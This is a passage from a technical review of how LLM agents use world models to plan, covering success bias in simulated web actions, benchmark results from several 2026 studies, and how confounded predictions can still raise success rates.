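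To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a predicted page. It often proposed an action that would help with the task but that the page did not offer. For example, an agent looking for a blue shirt might simulate a click on "Office Products" and then a click on a blue shirt. The next prediction would show the shirt's product page, and the branch would look successful. When this happens in every branch, the scores no longer distinguish good first actions from bad ones.

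A small calculation shows how much information this can remove. Suppose the next page contains the necessary link with probability 0.9 after action A and 0.2 after action B. If the model adds a missing link with probability h, the probabilities in the simulation become 0.9 + 0.1h and 0.2 + 0.8h, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.7 to

0.7 · (1 − h)

With h = 0.8, the simulated probabilities are 0.98 and 0.84. If the program simulates each action once and checks only whether the link is there, the two actions tie 83% of the time, compared with 26% if the model never adds a link.

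This *success bias* may be partly a form of self-delusion. People can click only on links that exist, so if a record of someone's browsing says "clicked the blue shirt", the page very likely showed a blue shirt. When the model has proposed the click itself, those words are not evidence about the page, but a model that continues the text may still treat them as evidence. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the decline to the invented actions and to errors accumulating over several steps.

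RAP avoided this problem in Blocksworld because its program proposed only moves that were legal in the predicted state. A web agent could reject a simulated click if the link or button is missing from the predicted page. WebDreamer predicts only a description of what changes, so its program has no complete list of links to check. Its scoring prompt includes a warning that simulated actions may not be available on the real site, but the longer simulations still did worse.

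Telling a model that an action fails may not be enough to make it predict the failure either. In one test of a robot video model by Yang and colleagues, the instruction described the robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed the robot lifting it.

### A larger web model and a deeper search

If poor predictions were the main obstacle, a world model with much more training on web pages should help. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WebWorld* with a model trained on more than a million recorded sequences from the open web. Their agent proposed a few actions, the world model predicted the next page for each, and another model scored the predictions. The test used MiniWoB++, a collection of short web tasks.

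| Predictions | Scoring | Search | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, one at a time | Best of 3 actions | 63.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, one at a time | Best of 3 actions | 64.8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o, in pairs | Best of 3 actions | 64.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, in pairs | Best of 3 actions | 65.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, in pairs | MCTS | 65.4 |
| WebWorld | GPT-5, in pairs | Best of 3 actions | 67.5 |

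The largest gain was 3.2 points. GPT-4o's success rate on this benchmark has a standard error of 1.9 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. MCTS gained 1.1 points, slightly less than the 1.2 points gained by comparing three actions. GPT-4o takes only about four steps on average to complete these tasks, so a deeper search can add little.

The scoring appears to matter as much as the predictions. Replacing GPT-5's predictions with WebWorld's added 1.0 point, while replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the scoring model added 2.0. Neither difference is large enough to be certain.

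Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld predicts overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. Their training data may have contributed to this, because it contains few actions that fail or have no visible effect. They removed steps where the page did not visibly change, and they kept only the successful runs from the part of the data in which agents carried out set tasks.

WebWorld was more useful as a source of training data. After fine-tuning on 8,000 simulated runs, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++ and from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a benchmark of longer web tasks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for generating training data than for search while an agent is working.

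### Agents with a perfect simulator

The trials described so far cannot separate the effects of bad predictions from the effects of using good predictions badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, separated the two by giving agents an exact copy of the environment. When an agent asked to simulate an action, the program cloned the current state, ran the action in the clone and returned the result. The results were therefore interventional and contained no prediction errors.

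One trial covered nine models that can read images and four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With access to a simulator, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for GPT-5 (from 47% to 48%) and GPT-5-mini (from 41% to 43%). Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every task and had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%.

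Many agents used the simulation results poorly. Some repeated the same simulations, some kept making new plans without acting, and others misread the outcome. They often simulated only the action they were already likely to take and did not compare it with alternatives. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every kind of task.

The step limit may account for part of the drop. In the published algorithm, a simulated action counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates every action first can take only half as many real actions. The researchers also found that agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often. This does not show that the calls caused the failures, since harder tasks could lead to both.

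These agents also had to decide when to simulate and how to use the result. In a tree search, an ordinary program makes most of those decisions. Koh and colleagues' search on copies of websites also had exact outcomes, because it actually carried out the clicks, and it improved the success rate. The trial by Qian and colleagues therefore shows that accurate predictions are not enough when the model directs the simulation, but it does not show that they would fail to help a search program.

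Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, found a benefit when the agent received predictions automatically. They gave an agent no prediction, a noisy one or a perfect one, and measured how often it chose the same action as a teacher. Perfect predictions raised agreement and noisy ones lowered it. Agreement with a teacher is a less direct measure than completed tasks, but the result suggests that an agent can use a correct prediction and that a bad one can be worse than none.

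Their own system, WorldEvolver, therefore hides the model's low-confidence predictions. It shows a prediction only if exp(ℓ) exceeds a threshold, where ℓ is the average log probability of the predicted tokens. This can remove guesses but would not remove self-delusion. In the box example, the observational model predicts a prize with probability 1, so its wrong prediction would pass any threshold.

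WorldEvolver also stores the results of the agent's real actions and adds the most similar ones to later prompts. This protects better against confounding, because the stored results followed the agent's own choices rather than those of someone with more information. On household and science tasks, agents with WorldEvolver succeeded more often than agents with the other world models tested.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026), the agent likewise learns from its own experience. After each attempt, a language model writes short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The program replays the attempt and keeps a fact only if it makes the model's predictions more accurate. Later searches include these facts in every prompt for proposing, predicting and scoring actions. The agent earned more reward than one that searched without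 such facts, and tests that removed parts of the system indicated that the facts contributed most of the gain. Holt and colleagues note that their filter is not a causal test. A fact that merely accompanied good results could also make the predictions more accurate.

### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent can also use a world model for just one important decision. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents check a purchase by simulating it first. The agent bought the product if the world model predicted success and otherwise kept shopping. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks for different limits on the number of checks.

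| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

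All seven agents did better with checks than without them. The individual gains are uncertain, since even at its best GPT-5 completed only about five more tasks out of 200. But if the checks had no effect and each agent were equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all seven improving with two checks would be less than 1%.

More checks did not always help. GPT-4o did best with a limit of 50 checks, but four of the seven agents did worse with that limit than with a limit of four. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's history with unusual text and change how it acts, so its behaviour no longer resembles the runs used to train the world model. Those runs came from GPT-4o, which may be why GPT-4o continued to benefit.

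Even a weak predictor can produce gains of this size. Let r be the probability that a product the agent wants to buy is right. Suppose the world model approves right products with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the agent keeps finding equally good candidates until the world model approves one, its success rate is

r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

With r = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, this is 0.24/0.66, so the agent improves from 30% to about 36% even though the world model approves most of the wrong products. Some of the gain could also come from the extra shopping, because a refusal gives the agent another chance to find a better product. A comparison with random refusals would measure this effect.

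The check also requires little prediction of an action's effects. It is already clear that clicking the button will buy the product. The agent has to check whether the product matches the request, and most of the relevant information is in the text. The trial is therefore better evidence that language models can catch mistakes than that they can predict the effects of actions.

### Trials with more recent models

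Several studies from the second half of 2026 use stronger models or harder environments. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to hidden factors. It studies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect at the same time. The study used records of human games without negotiation, and a rules engine to calculate what different orders would have done.

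When the prompt included every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B 65.1% of the time. With only the agent's own orders, as in a real decision, accuracy fell to 7.5% and 20.8%. In the phases where units move and fight, no model did better than a simple rule that carried out the agent's orders and left all other pieces where they were. The models also overestimated how often an agent's plans would succeed, and they were less helpful for choosing between actions when the other players' orders were hidden.

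Ni and colleagues split the prediction into two factors:

P(outcome | history, own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | history, own orders) · P(outcome | history, all orders)

The sum runs over all the orders that the other players might write. Since orders are secret and simultaneous, the agent's orders cannot influence the others in that turn, so an interventional prediction would use P(others' orders | history) as the first factor. The two versions agree if the history contains everything that made the players' orders depend on one another, but by default the prompts contained only the current board. A human player may support a Russian attack because the two cooperated on the previous turn, which makes the order a sign that Russia will attack, but the same order is not a sign of this when a search program tries it.

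Adding earlier turns to the prompt helped only a little, which suggests that this kind of confounding was not the main problem. The models may have been unable to predict what six other people would do. The study did not separate the two causes.

Current models can plan well with an outside predictor when the task is more predictable and a program organises the search. In *LaLa-World* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposes sequences of actions for simulated agents and robots, and a predictor that is not a language model returns a number estimating how far from the goal each sequence would end. Claude reached the goal in every trial of a task called Wall, using 90 simulated sequences per trial, and in 53.1% of trials on a set of kitchen robot tasks, using 80. Claude receives only the numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret predicted states, which was one of the difficulties Qian and colleagues observed.

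*MLE-World* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments, which can take hours to run. The model reads the code, the data description and the computing limits, and predicts whether the program will crash and how well it will perform. The search uses these predictions to choose which program to repair or improve, and a separate rule determines when to actually run one. The developers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important to reject. Hidden knowledge is less of a concern here because the result depends mainly on the code and the computer.

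An agent can also make predictions within its own reasoning, without a separate search. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training a model to predict environments raised its accuracy on terminal commands from 69.9% to 78.3% and also improved its performance as an agent. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing table would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the table. It then changed the list of recipients instead. Before the training, the model got the order of the two checks wrong and ran out of time. The prediction relies on a rule about how the server works, which holds no matter who changes the settings or why.

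*Seer* (2026) predicts the responses of research tools so that an agent can compare possible next steps before calling a tool. It learns to score steps from how recorded runs ended and how many more steps they needed. If the recorded agents were less capable than the current one, these scores could undervalue steps that help only when the agent acts well afterwards. This is the predictor-policy incoherence that Douglas and colleagues described.

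### How biased predictions can still raise success

A model can improve an agent's results even when it mispredicts the effect of an action. Suppose careful shoppers always read the reviews and buy the right product 80% of the time, while hurried shoppers never read them and succeed 40% of the time. If reading reviews raises anyone's chance by only 5 points, the other 35 points of the gap come from the shoppers' carefulness. An observational model would predict that reading reviews adds 40 points. An agent that searches with this model would read the reviews and succeed 5 points more often, so a trial would show an improvement even though the predicted effect was eight times too large.

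This can happen whenever skilled people tend to choose good actions. As in the box example, the bias does harm only when it changes the ranking, for instance if reading the reviews takes so long that a gain of 5 points is not worth the time.

An average can also hide harm in a small group of tasks. If search raises success by 6 points in the 95% of tasks without a relevant hidden factor and lowers it by 20 points in the other 5%, success still rises by 4.7 points overall. None of the web trials reported separate results for tasks where the people in the training data probably knew something that the agent did not.

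A failure to improve also doesn't show that the predictions were confounded, because most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse with a simulator that could not be confounded.
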